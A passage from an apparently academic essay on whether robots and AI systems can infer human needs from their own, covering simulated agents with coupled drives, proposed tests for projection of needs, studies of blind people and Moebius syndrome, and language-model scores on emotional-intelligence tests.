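An invented example shows how much this last difference can matter. Let d be a shortfall from 0, when the need is met, to 1, when nothing is left. A person's loss is d², plus 100 at d = 1, when she dies. The machine can save its state and restart, so its own loss is d² up to a ceiling of 0.25, which covers the delay and bother of a restart. It estimates the person's loss as the loss it would have from the same shortfall.

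| Shortfall d | Person's true cost | Machine's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.25 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 101 | 0.25 | −100.75 |

The machine's estimates are exactly right up to d = 0.5, so anyone who tested it only on mildly hungry people would conclude that it understood hunger. At d = 0.9 it estimates 0.25 when the true value is 0.81, and at d = 1 it still estimates 0.25 when the true value is 101.

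The error would affect whom the machine helped. Suppose it has one meal, which reduces a shortfall by 0.4, and must choose between a person with a shortfall of 0.9 and one with a shortfall of 0.5. The meal would reduce the true harm to the first person from 0.81 to 0.25, a gain of 0.56, and to the second from 0.25 to 0.01, a gain of 0.24. The machine gets the second gain right but estimates the first as 0, because it puts the harm at 0.25 both before and after the meal. It therefore feeds the person who needs the meal less. Scaling up its estimates wouldn't help, because the first gain would still be 0.

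The machine misjudges the person's costs because their cost curves have different shapes. Whether they run on electricity or food doesn't enter the calculation. If the person is replaced with a second machine that uses the same electricity as the first but cannot save its state, so that its cost is d², plus 100 at d = 1, the first machine makes the same errors about it. The second machine would estimate a person's costs without error, although it has never eaten.

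The example makes the machine's task easier by giving it d. In the waiting room, the machine would have to infer the woman's shortfall from how she looked and what she said, and the differences between a stomach and a battery gauge would matter again.

One way to correct the machine is to tell it how harm to a person grows as a need goes unmet, but it would then rely on a learned model for the most important part of the estimate. The other is to make it mortal in Christov-Moore and colleagues' sense, so that the harm to it also jumps at the end. That jump would have to be about the right size, and designers would have to withhold backups, which are easy to provide. Lim and Yalçin note that robots can build on one another's learning from saved checkpoints, so a company that owned a thousand care robots would have little reason to let one of them lose everything it had learned.

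### Pain and damage signals

Pain and damage signals are most alike in showing where an injury is. A strain sensor in the robot's left wrist locates the damage, and the pain in the boy's broken wrist usually does the same. Both also lead to similar protective behavior. The boy holds his arm still and won't let anyone touch it, and a robot could take the load off a damaged joint and work with its other arm. From this similarity alone, the robot might correctly predict that the boy won't want to take his coat off.

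Unpleasantness is harder to match. Lim and Yalçin observe that a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, returns to its charger when its battery is low, yet people don't readily say that it feels bad. They describe an artificial insula, a hub that would mark states of the robot's body as good or bad before anything else responded to them. Signals from a low battery and a stuck wheel would both pass through this hub and could turn on the same red light. They doubt that a ready-made table of bad states and responses would amount to feeling, and think the robot would have to learn these connections through experience, as infants do.

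Christov-Moore and colleagues offer a more exact substitute for unpleasantness. In the theory they draw on, a state is negative for an agent when it lowers the agent's predicted chances of continuing to function, and it becomes stress when the agent can't correct this immediately. Such a state would interrupt the robot's other work and make it learn, as pain does. But pain doesn't follow predictions so closely. By the time the boy is sitting in the hospital, his prospects have improved a good deal since he fell, and he knows his wrist will heal, but it hurts as much as before. A robot that modeled his pain on its own predictions would conclude that the worst was over when he arrived.

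If de Vignemont and Jacob are right that empathizing with pain means imagining only how awful it is, the robot's damage signal doesn't help it empathize, because the signal registers damage but not awfulness.

Some people also go on hurting for years after an injury has healed, whereas the robot's damage signal stops when a technician replaces the part. The closest machine equivalent is a faulty sensor that signals damage in an intact arm. A technician would treat that as an error and disconnect the sensor. If the robot used this as its model for a man with chronic back pain, it would correctly infer that his back had healed but wrongly dismiss his pain as a false alarm.

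### Grief

*Sensing, feeling and consciousness* places love among the things that bodies need, listing "the right kind of love" with food, drink and a temperate climate as something that feelings prompt people to seek. This may describe a lonely man quite well, but the widower's lack is different from that of the hungry woman beside him. Any meal would help her, whereas he wants one particular person, his late wife.

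Power, compute and spare parts are all replaceable. The robot can charge from any socket and works equally well with either of two identical motors. So a machine's ordinary losses lack what makes the widower's loss grief, which is that the person he lost can't be replaced.

A robot can lose something unique, such as the only key to an encrypted store that holds six years of its memories. But if an engineer recovers the memories in some other way, the robot has lost nothing that matters. The widower would still have lost his wife even if his friends replaced much of what she did for him by cooking, keeping him company and paying his rent.

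A closer case is a household robot that has spent those six years with one man. It can predict when he will wake, what he will ask for and when he would rather be left alone. On Christov-Moore and colleagues' account, it might have come to treat him as part of itself because he is so reliable. When he dies, its predictions fail all day, which resembles one part of grief, as when a widow lays two places at the table. Then a new owner moves in, the robot learns her habits, and within a few months it predicts as well as ever. On this account, the robot then has nothing left to correct, but a widower who has remarried happily may still grieve for his first wife.

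Engineers might try to build in the missing attachment by giving the robot a variable whose set point is that this one man is alive. After his death the variable could never return to its set point, so the drive it produces would stay high. But Keramati and Gutkin's rule rewards only falls in drive, and no action could reduce this part of it. If drive is a plain sum of squares, the variable would add the same amount before and after every action, and so cancel out of the reward. The robot would have a permanent need that had no effect on its behaviour, whereas grief affects what people do throughout the day.

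Another approach would start from the body. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* describes the feelings that belong to emotions as patterned combinations of bodily changes, as when a faster heartbeat contributes to fear. Grief's bodily changes include lost sleep and appetite, and a robot with enough needs could perhaps produce a similar pattern of disturbance. But influenza could produce a similar pattern too, so the robot would also have to connect the disturbance with the man who died. It could learn only from grieving people, or from what they have written, that they make this connection.

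### What a machine would have to imagine with

Even a perfect match in function might leave the robot unable to grasp what hunger is like, just as Nagel thought people could not grasp what it is like to be a bat. The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that people can be similarly unable to grasp their own future experiences. She calls some experiences transformative, partly because nobody can know what they are like before having them. Her best-known example is having a first child. If she is right, a woman can read every book about motherhood and still not know what it will be like for her. Similarly, a robot that learned about hunger from text might not know what hunger is like, however much it had read.

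Amy Kind, another philosopher, has replied that people can imagine unfamiliar experiences by building on familiar ones. Someone who has never fasted might imagine the hunger of a missed lunch lasting two days, then add the light-headedness of standing up too fast and the way they keep thinking about an unpaid bill. The result may not be exact, but it is probably better than nothing, and a person who has fasted can say which parts to change. The man who thought of his worst cramp to understand labour pains was doing the same thing, but with only one experience to build on.

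This method needs some experiences to start from. If the robot feels nothing, it can combine descriptions of a missed lunch and an unpaid bill, and perhaps describe fasting very well, but it has no feeling to stretch or add to. If it does feel something, it may have only a few feelings to build from, and they might be ones no person has had.

Whether a machine could feel anything is disputed. Solms and colleagues think one could, in Nagel's sense that there would be something it is like to be it, and they are developing a candidate. Their agent lives in a simple virtual world and has three needs that can't substitute for one another. It can't directly access the state of its body, so it infers from limited signals which need is most pressing. It then acts according to how confident it is of meeting that need. They argue that a state is a feeling if it is good or bad for the agent, differs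 in kind from its other needs and takes priority over them.

They insist that needs differ in kind because a single total would be dangerous. If needs were added together, an animal in a burning building that was eight-tenths overheated and eight-tenths suffocated could reduce the total by moving away from the flames, and then die from lack of oxygen.

Solms and colleagues also suggest why the badness of a state might be common to very different beings. Two people could behave alike even if one saw red where the other saw green, but someone who felt pleasure where others felt pain would probably make choices that killed him. So if a need that an agent must meet to survive feels like anything, how it feels can't be arbitrary. They concede that the argument depends on that condition. A robot whose needs did feel like something might have a sense of things going badly to base empathy on, even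 if its low charge felt nothing like hunger.

Others think it would take a living body. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes Thomas Fuchs's view that the feeling of being alive belongs to the life process of the whole organism, and that no model computed inside it could produce that feeling. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) calls a robot weakly embodied if an engineer made and assembled its parts, and strongly embodied only if its own activity produces and maintains them. By this standard, Man and Damasio's robot would still be weakly embodied after mending a cut in its skin, unless it had also made the skin. Heylighen's objection is that language models lack the vulnerability that feeling requires, so it might apply less to a robot that could really be harmed. The two sides also partly agree, since Solms and colleagues report that Anil Seth, who defends a biological view of consciousness,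 accepts that robots with real needs for energy and an intact structure might count as artificially alive.

Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Sentience*, define sentience in terms of computation and propose that it requires certain sensory signals to be both persistent and qualitative. This definition doesn't make feeling depend on needs, so a machine with a camera could presumably satisfy it without having to maintain its own power supply. The machine might then be able to draw on its own experiences of colour to simulate someone else's, but those experiences would help it very little in simulating hunger.

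There is no agreed test to settle the matter. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness chose as the most convincing test whether an animal keeps returning to a place where it received a drug that feels good but doesn't feed it. Zebrafish do this, and Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would too, but they don't think this alone would prove that it felt anything. A machine with no feelings would also keep going back until it ran out of fuel if a faulty sensor registered the drug as food.

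## Artificial agents that read others' needs through their own

Researchers can test whether one machine can work out another's needs from its own without first settling whether machines can feel. They can build simulated agents that have a need, put two of them together and count how often one helps the other. They can also change one thing about an agent, such as whether it sees its partner's state, and keep everything else the same, which is hardly possible with people.

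### A partner that can't reach the food

Yoshida and Man based their first simulation on experiments by Frans de Waal, in which capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach. The simulated agent with the food is the Possessor. At each step it either eats or passes food to the Partner, which can't act. Each agent's energy is high or low. High energy has a one-in-ten chance of turning low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. If either agent stays low for ten steps in a row, the run ends.

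The Possessor learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward, and its reward is the fall in its drive. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of it. In the "none" condition, its drive depends only on its own energy and it can't see the Partner's. In the "cognitive" condition it sees the Partner's energy, but its drive is still only its own. In the "affective" condition it can't see the Partner's energy, but the researchers add the Partner's drive to its own:

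D = D_self + w × D_partner.

The weight w is 0.5, so the Partner's need counts half as much as the Possessor's. Adding a partner's drive in this way is called coupling. The "full" condition combines coupling with sight of the Partner's energy.

Only the coupled Possessors learned to share, and a rough calculation explains why. An agent's drive in this simulation is about 2.9 higher when its energy is low than when it is high. If a Possessor with high energy passes the food to a Partner with low energy, the Possessor has a one-in-ten chance of its own energy turning low, an average loss of about 0.3. A coupled Possessor also gains half of the Partner's 2.9, or about 1.5, while an uncoupled one gains nothing. Seeing the Partner's energy doesn't change this loss or gain, so a Possessor that can only see it still gains nothing by passing the food.

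The cognitive Possessor could tell exactly when the Partner was low on energy but let it starve. The affective Possessor had a reason to help but couldn't tell when help was necessary. It passed food very often, which kept the Partner's energy high. The full Possessor was more likely to pass food when the Partner was actually low on energy.

Helping takes more work in the second simulation. The Partner sits at the left end of a row of five squares and the food is at the right end, so the Possessor has to fetch the food, carry it across and hand it over. Energy now varies continuously around a set point of 0. It falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each piece of food, and the run ends if either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. One piece of food lasts an agent about 33 steps, and a delivery takes ten, including the walk back. If the walk is ignored, a coupled Possessor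 gains more by feeding the Partner than by feeding itself once the Partner's shortfall is about twice its own.

In the third simulation, both agents move around a two-dimensional field and can feed each other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move, and an accident occasionally drops an agent to that level. It then starves in about 300 steps unless the other brings it food. Yoshida and Man describe a coupled agent that fetched food for its stranded partner, which could then move again. In both of these simulations, agents without coupling didn't learn to help, whether or not they could see their partner's energy.

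### Reading a partner's expression

In these first experiments, the simulation supplied the Partner's true energy whenever the Possessor needed it. Animals have to rely on faces, postures and cries, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent an outward expression, a list of five numbers that the other could see. The same fixed network with random weights turned each agent's energy into its expression.

The Possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so its self-decoder can learn to infer the energy from the expression. The decoder trains only on the Possessor's own states, and the Possessor then applies it unchanged to the Partner's expression. In effect, the Possessor estimates the Partner's energy as the level at which it would itself have had that expression. It squares this level to estimate the Partner's drive and, if it is coupled, adds half of that estimate to its own drive.

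Yoshida and Man ran each version 20 times in the row of five squares. As a check, they ran versions whose decoder kept its random starting weights. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| What the Possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Sight of the Partner's expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |
| Sight of the Partner's decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
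| Coupling | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Coupling and sight of the expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupling and sight of the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

A Partner that started at its set point and never ate would last 333 steps, so the Possessors without coupling gave practically no help. Coupling made the pair survive several times as long. Letting coupled Possessors also see the Partner raised average survival further, but the intervals overlap, so this difference is less certain.

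Surprisingly, untrained decoders also led to some helping when the Possessor was coupled, even though a random decoder has not been trained to interpret the Partner's expression. Yoshida and Man did not see this effect in the first simulation, and they suggest it may arise because energy varies continuously in the second. Another possible explanation is that a random decoder's output sometimes moves further from zero, by chance, as the Partner starves. Its square then rises too, and the Possessor is rewarded for feeding the Partner even though its estimate of the Partner's energy is badly wrong. The very wide intervals are consistent with this, since they suggest that some runs went well and others went hardly better than with no help. Useful help may therefore require only an estimate that moves in the right direction.

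### When the partner's expressions mean something else

Yoshida and Man assume "some level of physiological similarity" between the agents. In their simulation the similarity is complete, since both agents need energy, have the same set point and express a given energy level in the same way. Let a(d) be the Possessor's expression when its energy is d below the set point, and b(d) the Partner's. The self-decoder takes b(d) and finds the deficit that would have produced the same expression in the Possessor, a⁻¹(b(d)). This equals d only if the two agents express that deficit in the same way.

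An invented example shows what could happen if the two agents expressed hunger differently. Suppose each agent expresses hunger only through its loudness. The Possessor gets louder as it gets hungrier, with a loudness of 10 × deficit, while the Partner gets quieter, with a loudness of 10 × (1 − deficit). When the Partner's deficit is 0.9, its loudness is 1. The Possessor would have that loudness at a deficit of 0.1, so it infers that the Partner is nearly full. It estimates the Partner's drive as 0.1², or 0.01, and the weighted drive as 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.005. The true weighted drive is 0.5 × 0.9², or 0.405.

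The Possessor would also learn the wrong lesson from helping. If it gives the Partner a piece of food worth 0.1, the Partner's deficit falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and its loudness rises from 1 to 2. The Possessor reads this as the deficit doubling from 0.1 to 0.2. Its estimate of the weighted drive rises from 0.005 to 0.02, so it gets a negative reward for feeding a starving Partner. Its estimate would be lowest when the Partner's deficit is 1, because the Partner is then silent. A parent could make the same mistake about a small child who cries loudly with a cold but goes quiet when seriously ill.

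At a deficit of 0.5, both agents have a loudness of 5 and the Possessor reads the Partner correctly, so a researcher who tested the pair only at that deficit would find nothing wrong.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) tested the effect of a false reading in a small agent with hand-written rules. When the agent received its partner's true energy level through the coupling, it fetched food and carried it down a corridor to the partner. When Sanyal fed an incorrect energy signal into the same coupling, the agent stopped helping and ate the food itself.

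In the invented example, two correctly labelled cases are enough to repair the decoder. Suppose the Possessor learns that the Partner had a loudness of 8 at a deficit of 0.2 and a loudness of 3 at a deficit of 0.7. The deficit rises by 0.5 as the loudness falls by 5, so the slope is −0.1, and the line through both points is

deficit = 1 − 0.1 × loudness.

For a loudness of 1 this gives 0.9, and the weighted drive is the correct 0.405. The Possessor has only learned something about the Partner; its own need, set point and expressions haven't changed. As with the chilli peppers, a single case would not have been enough.

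Two examples are enough here because the relationship is a straight line and the labels are exact. A more complicated expression would take more examples, each with a label, which could come from the Partner's report of its energy or from a gauge. If the Partner needed warmth instead of food, relabelling its sounds as energy levels wouldn't help, because the decoder can only output an amount of energy. The Possessor would need a category for warmth as well as new examples.

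### Where the concern came from

These simulations do not show that sharing a need leads to caring about it, because Yoshida and Man added the Partner's drive to the Possessor's themselves. Christov-Moore and colleagues cite the coupling result in support of their account, on which care comes from extending the boundaries of the self to include others, but the researchers extended those boundaries, not the agents. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an earlier version of the work without the self-decoder, Yoshida and Man call the coupling term "hypothetical" and conclude that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's regulation of its own body.

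The two agents had the same need in all four conditions, but without coupling this produced no helping, even from the cognitive Possessor, which knew the Partner's state exactly. In the first simulation this result follows almost directly from the design, since eating is always the best action for a Possessor that counts only its own drive. Sanyal says explicitly that the hand-written agent is similar, because without coupling the partner's state can't affect the score the agent uses to choose its actions. The result therefore doesn't show that observation could never lead to helping in a richer system.

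The two-dimensional field is a fairer test of whether care could develop out of self-interest. Either agent may have an accident and need the other to bring it food, so each has some reason to keep its partner alive. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect care to arise in a similar situation, but uncoupled agents still didn't learn to help. They might have done so with more frequent accidents or longer training. An agent on the field has an accident only about once in 2,000 steps, so it would seldom benefit from having a living partner.

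Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite a simulation in which an agent gave up some of its own freedom of action to let a pet move more, although it had no explicit goal of benefiting the pet. The agent did this when its representation included the pet's states, so the result again depended on how the agent was set up to take account of the other.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) also separates prediction from concern. Its agents repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Each agent models its opponent as having a mind structured like its own, and learns how cooperative or vengeful the opponent is from its moves. A separate weight sets how much the opponent's results matter to the agent. When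 that weight was zero, agents that had learned to predict their opponents still mostly betrayed them. When both agents' weights were high enough, they kept cooperating, but an agent with a much higher weight than its opponent's could be exploited. Albarracin and colleagues point out that they set the weight themselves and that it doesn't arise from the agent's own needs.

Coupling also doesn't ensure that help succeeds. When Sanyal made the agents use up energy faster, no agent rescued its partner in time at any of the five coupling strengths tested, from zero to one.

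### Imagining oneself in the other's place

The self-decoder starts from an expression. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, start from the other's situation. Their agent learns a value function, V, which estimates how much reward it can expect from any situation it is in. To judge how another agent is doing, it constructs a picture of the scene in which the two have changed places and applies V to that. In simplified form, it then acts to increase

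β × V(own situation) + (1 − β) × V(the other's situation),

where β is its selfishness. At β = 1 it ignores the other completely. The same V appears in both terms, so the agent changes its imagined position but keeps its own values. This is the self-projection that failed Smith's man when he tried to imagine being in labour.

Bussmann and colleagues tried the method in two small worlds. In one, a robot shared a room with a wandering cat, and when they collided, the one above or to the right harmed the other. More selfish robots harmed the cat more often, which made them safer, because the cat was the only danger. Less selfish robots took longer to learn but eventually survived without harming it. In the other world, a robot and a human collected batteries, each worth a little less to its collector than the one before. Their shares were most equal when the robot gave both equal weight. A robot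 with a selfishness of 0.25 took fewer batteries than the human.

The method worked in both worlds because the other agent's interests matched the robot's. Collisions were bad for both the cat and the robot, and the simulated human wanted batteries too. Bussmann and colleagues expect the method to fail where values differ. In their example, a robot may get a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not. A robot that valued the cat's situation with its own V might bring a hungry cat to the socket because V rates being there highly. They also mention two people who disagree about whether a food is disgusting or delicious, so the failure doesn't require different bodies. They suggest, as one remedy, letting the other agent signal when something very bad has happened to it, so that the robot can learn where its empathy fails.

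They did not test the failure, but a later experiment came closer. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) had each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it saw, what it did and what happened next. The agent then used this model to estimate other agents' rewards from what they went through. In one game, five agents earned a point for each apple they ate, but apples stopped growing unless somebody cleaned a river, which earned no points. Agents that judged each other by their own reward model produced about as many apples as agents that could see each other's true rewards, and usually shared the apples more evenly.

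In this game, an agent that spent all its time cleaning might stop eating apples, and its model of their value could deteriorate, much as some people can't recall how severe their own hardship was. Mohamed and colleagues therefore stored occasions on which the agent had received a reward and retrained the model on them.

In a further test, apples were worth two points to two of the five agents and one point to the rest. The agents that got one point per apple underestimated an apple's value to those two, who overestimated its value to the others. Yet under each of three ways of taking others into account, the worst-off agent had a higher return when the agents judged by their own values than when they saw true rewards (101 against 1, 224 against 117 and 121 against 16).

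This result supports self-reference less than it seems to, because the agents that could see the true rewards did not act on the difference in value either. In every version, agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the others. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the experiment leaves open whether judging by one's own values misleads an agent that would otherwise respond to the difference. The agents also differed only in how much they valued apples. Mohamed and colleagues say that a model of one's own reward cannot capture another agent's rewards if those come from entirely different events. A robot never rewarded for eating would predict no reward when the hungry woman eats her first meal since yesterday.

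### Learning what the other wants

An agent can use its own values to model an agent with different ones if it first learns which things it values correspond to the things the other values. In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023) criticize Bussmann and colleagues' method for assuming that the other agent shares the learner's values. In their example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice sees another person enjoying liquorice, and can understand the enjoyment by imagining that the liquorice is chocolate.

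EMOTE learns such substitutions by observing the other agent's actions. Suppose the learner collects green pellets and the other agent collects red ones. The other moves left towards a red pellet, where the learner would have gone down towards a green one. A network then alters the learner's picture of the scene as little as it can while making the learner's own choice match the other's move. Swapping the colours achieves this. The learner applies its own value function to the altered picture and takes the result as the other's values.

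In two of Senadeera and colleagues' games, the learner could open a door for the other agent by stepping on a button, at a small loss to itself. Learners using EMOTE opened it about as often as those using an earlier method, or more often. In two other games, the learner could earn points by harming the other agent, and learners using EMOTE did so less often than selfish learners. People could also make sense of the altered pictures. The other agent's pellets usually turned into the learner's own kind, and the learner's pellets, which the other agent ignored, turned into bare floor.

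With EMOTE, the care robot might notice that the hungry woman keeps moving towards the canteen, and picture the canteen as a charger. It could then predict which door she would use and that a locked door would bother her. This works only if something in the robot's world corresponds to her food. Senadeera and colleagues define the degree of analogy between two agents as the fraction of features that have such a counterpart, and say that the method needs enough of them. The robot may have no counterpart for the widower's wife.

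EMOTE also keeps the other's values on the learner's own scale, which makes training more stable. The robot would therefore assume that the woman wants lunch about as much as it wants to charge. The machine that could save its state and restart went wrong by making this kind of assumption.

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, let the observer's values change as well. They trained one agent to collect food on a small grid and another to reach the grid's lower-left edge. A third system started as a copy of the food collector, watched the edge-seeker and gradually adjusted itself to predict what it saw, with a penalty for changing too much from the original copy. It had no information about which moving object was the agent, and a decoy moved at random. After about 35 rounds, its imitation of the edge-seeker performed nearly as well as the original.

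The observer had never sought an edge, so its own goal did not have to match the target's. But both agents had the same design and operated on the same kind of grid, and Kuhn and colleagues have not tested how performance changes as the agents become less alike. They compared the system with a random walk and with the edge-seeker, but reported no comparison with a system that began with no goal, so it is unclear how much the food collector's experience contributed.

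An observer could also learn what another agent values without starting from its own values. *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) describes a helper that never received its partner's rewards and had to explore to find out which actions were more or less desirable for the partner. The partner did worst when the helper pursued only its own rewards. The helper's estimates are a learned model of the partner, which it can build without ever having had the partner's needs.

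### Testing with needs that call for different help

An agent that projects its own needs onto a target will still give the right help whenever their needs require the same help. To detect the fault, a tester has to choose cases where their needs require different help. Suppose the care robot's processor works best in a cold room, and the robot controls the heating for a patient who is shivering in a thin gown. If the robot turns the heating down, it is projecting its own need for cold onto the patient.

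The robot should be outside the patient's room when it does this. Otherwise it might turn the heating down for its own benefit, and the tester couldn't distinguish selfishness from a misreading. The agent should also have at least two kinds of help to choose from, each requiring the same sacrifice. The Possessor that misread the quiet Partner could only give or withhold food. It was coupled but misjudged the Partner's hunger, so it would have withheld food, exactly as a Possessor with no coupling would.

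A tester could use these invented cases for an agent that can be both hungry and cold and can give either food or a blanket.

| Agent's state | Target's state | Help the target needs | Help from an agent that projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and warm | Hungry and warm | Food | Food |
| Hungry and warm | Fed and cold | Blanket | Food |
| Fed and cold | Hungry and warm | Food | Blanket |
| Fed and warm | Hungry and warm | Food | None |

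A tester who always pairs two equally hungry agents produces only the first case, which can't reveal projection. The third and fourth cases have the same target, so any difference in the help it gets must come from the agent's own state. Some cases should involve severe needs, since an agent may judge mild needs well and serious ones badly.

In the experiment with the apples, Mohamed and colleagues could not tell whether self-reference misled their agents, because even agents that saw the true values ignored the difference. A tester should therefore first give an agent the target's true needs and check that it hands over the blanket when the target is cold. If it doesn't, its choices in the other cases are weak evidence of how it reads needs.

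An agent that chooses correctly every time may have started from its own response and corrected it, or may never have used its own response at all. A tester can find out which by changing an artificial agent's needs after training. If the tester raises the temperature at which a robot's processor works best, and the robot then starts setting a patient's room warmer, it has been using its own needs as a model of the patient's.

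## Modelling human needs from learned knowledge

The care robot might bring the shivering patient a blanket only because it has read that people in thin gowns get cold. Some people also have to rely on learned models like this all their lives, because they have never seen or done things that others see and do every day.

### Colour and seeing for people blind from birth

A woman blind from birth can say that bananas are yellow because people have told her so. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables very accurately. But they made no use of colour when the researchers asked them to sort the fruit and vegetables into groups, so knowing the colours did not affect how similar they thought the fruits were.

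Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) found another kind of gap when they asked blind and sighted people about animals. Both groups agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group judged bears to be larger than cows. This is probably because people often mention how big elephants are but seldom compare bears with cows. If so, a learned model should be weakest on things that most people can see for themselves and don't mention. The silent falls that Danziger's patients misjudged fit this pattern.

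First-hand experience seems to add detail. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted participants conveyed words through silent gestures. Blind participants produced gestures less often for animals and for objects people don't handle, but just as often for objects people do handle, such as a banana. They also listed fewer perceptual features of animals, though the two groups shared most of their knowledge. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, which compared 21 people blind from birth with 22 sighted people, found that the brain develops specialized responses to "visual" concepts even without sight.

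A blind person also has to understand what others learn by seeing, for example that a man who glances through a shop window now knows the shop is empty. *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children* explains that blindness affects two sources of knowledge about minds, because a blind child can't watch faces and movements and has never found anything out by looking. If people could understand seeing only by simulating it, she shouldn't be able to understand it. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009) had adults listen to stories about what characters came to believe by seeing or hearing. Those blind from birth used much the same brain regions as sighted listeners, even for the stories about seeing.

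Blind people could have brain activity similar to sighted people's and still misjudge others. In *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication*, Sak-Wernicka (2015) tested how well blind and sighted adults recognized the intentions, feelings and beliefs of people in natural conversations. The blind adults could reason about minds just as well, but they differed in which mental states they recognized. Sak-Wernicka attributes this to their getting less information during a conversation. For example, a blind listener knows what embarrassment is but may not notice that a speaker is embarrassed, because the listener can't see the speaker glance at the floor.

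Much of this knowledge probably comes through language. In *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave children aged 7 to 10 tasks about characters with false beliefs. The 23 totally blind children scored lower than the 60 sighted children, and the size of the gap depended on verbal ability. *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment* found no delay on verbal tasks, although many of the children in that study were older and might already have caught up.

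Deaf children are a useful comparison because they can see. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children* included 12 who were first exposed to sign language up to seven years late. A brain region that normally responds selectively to other people's thoughts was less selective in these children, and resembled that of younger children with as little experience of language. The deaf children already had wishes and beliefs of their own to use as a model, but apparently they also needed to learn through speech or sign what other people think.

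### Recognizing expressions one cannot make

According to some simulation accounts, people recognize a smile partly by covertly making one. People with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that paralyses both sides of the face from birth, can't do this. Rives Bogart and Matsumoto (2010) tested 37 adults with the syndrome online and found that they recognized expressions as accurately as other people did. Later evidence has been mixed.

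*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports five difficult experiments on 11 people with the syndrome. Four did worse than the controls in one experiment, four did worse in several, and three did as well as the controls in all five. The controls were 25 young, highly educated adults, so they were hard to match. If people needed to make an expression to recognize it efficiently, nobody with the syndrome should have matched them.

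In contrast, *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation* found that 13 affected children, aged about nine, had weaker bodily reactions to moving faces than 16 other children and were slightly worse at recognizing the emotions. *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* suggests that age might matter because adults may have worked out other ways of reading a face, which young children haven't had time to do. It also notes that a large study of adults that found no deficit measured both their performance and their paralysis only indirectly.

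The children's difficulty may have another cause. The syndrome also restricts eye movements and often comes with vision problems, and *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence* describes difficulties with faces in general. Someone who struggles to tell two faces apart may well struggle to tell fear from surprise, whether or not she can make either expression. Better evidence for simulation comes from ordinary observers. According to *Degenerate pathway for processing smile and other emotional expressions*, studies that interfere with the brain's motor and sensory regions suggest that these regions help people recognize emotions. As with pain, people who can simulate may rely on it, while those who never could may use another method.

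People with Moebius syndrome lack facial movement, but they have been happy and frightened like anyone else, so they can connect the look of a smile with a feeling they know. A language model has never made a facial expression either, and it may never have felt happiness or fear.

### Tests of emotional understanding

A large language model learns from a vast amount of text, mostly by predicting what comes next. It has never eaten a meal or lost a loved one, but it has processed many accounts by people who have. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five tests designed for people to six models, all since overtaken by newer ones: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 flash and DeepSeek V3. Each model took every test ten times. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared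 with 56 per cent for the people in the original validation studies.

| What the test asks | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Which emotion a person in a short story feels | 60% | 78% |
| Which two emotions a person in a longer story feels | 67% | 85% |
| What someone in an upsetting situation should do | 52% | 78% |
| What you would think after a setback at work | 56% | 86% |
| What you would do about a colleague's emotion | 45% | 75% |

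One item in the first test concerns Alfonso, whose unpleasant supervisor has just left, and the choices include joy, regret and relief. A model can choose relief without ever having had a supervisor.

The models may also have seen some of the questions before, since complete lists for the first three tests are publicly available and may have been in the training text, perhaps with discussions of the answers. The models' lead was largest on the other two tests, which suggests that they were not simply remembering answers. But those two tests ask people what they themselves would think or do, so a person who admits that he would blame his boss loses points, while a model that chooses the most sensible option does not. The larger lead may therefore have more to do with human candour than with the models' understanding.

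Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the tests, with 105 new scenarios. Raters judged 88 per cent of these not to be very similar to any of the originals. When 467 people took both versions, they scored 63 per cent on the new questions and 62 per cent on the old. The new tests varied widely in difficulty, with people getting 93 per cent right on one and 47 per cent on another. Even so, a model that had only memorized answers could hardly have written these tests.

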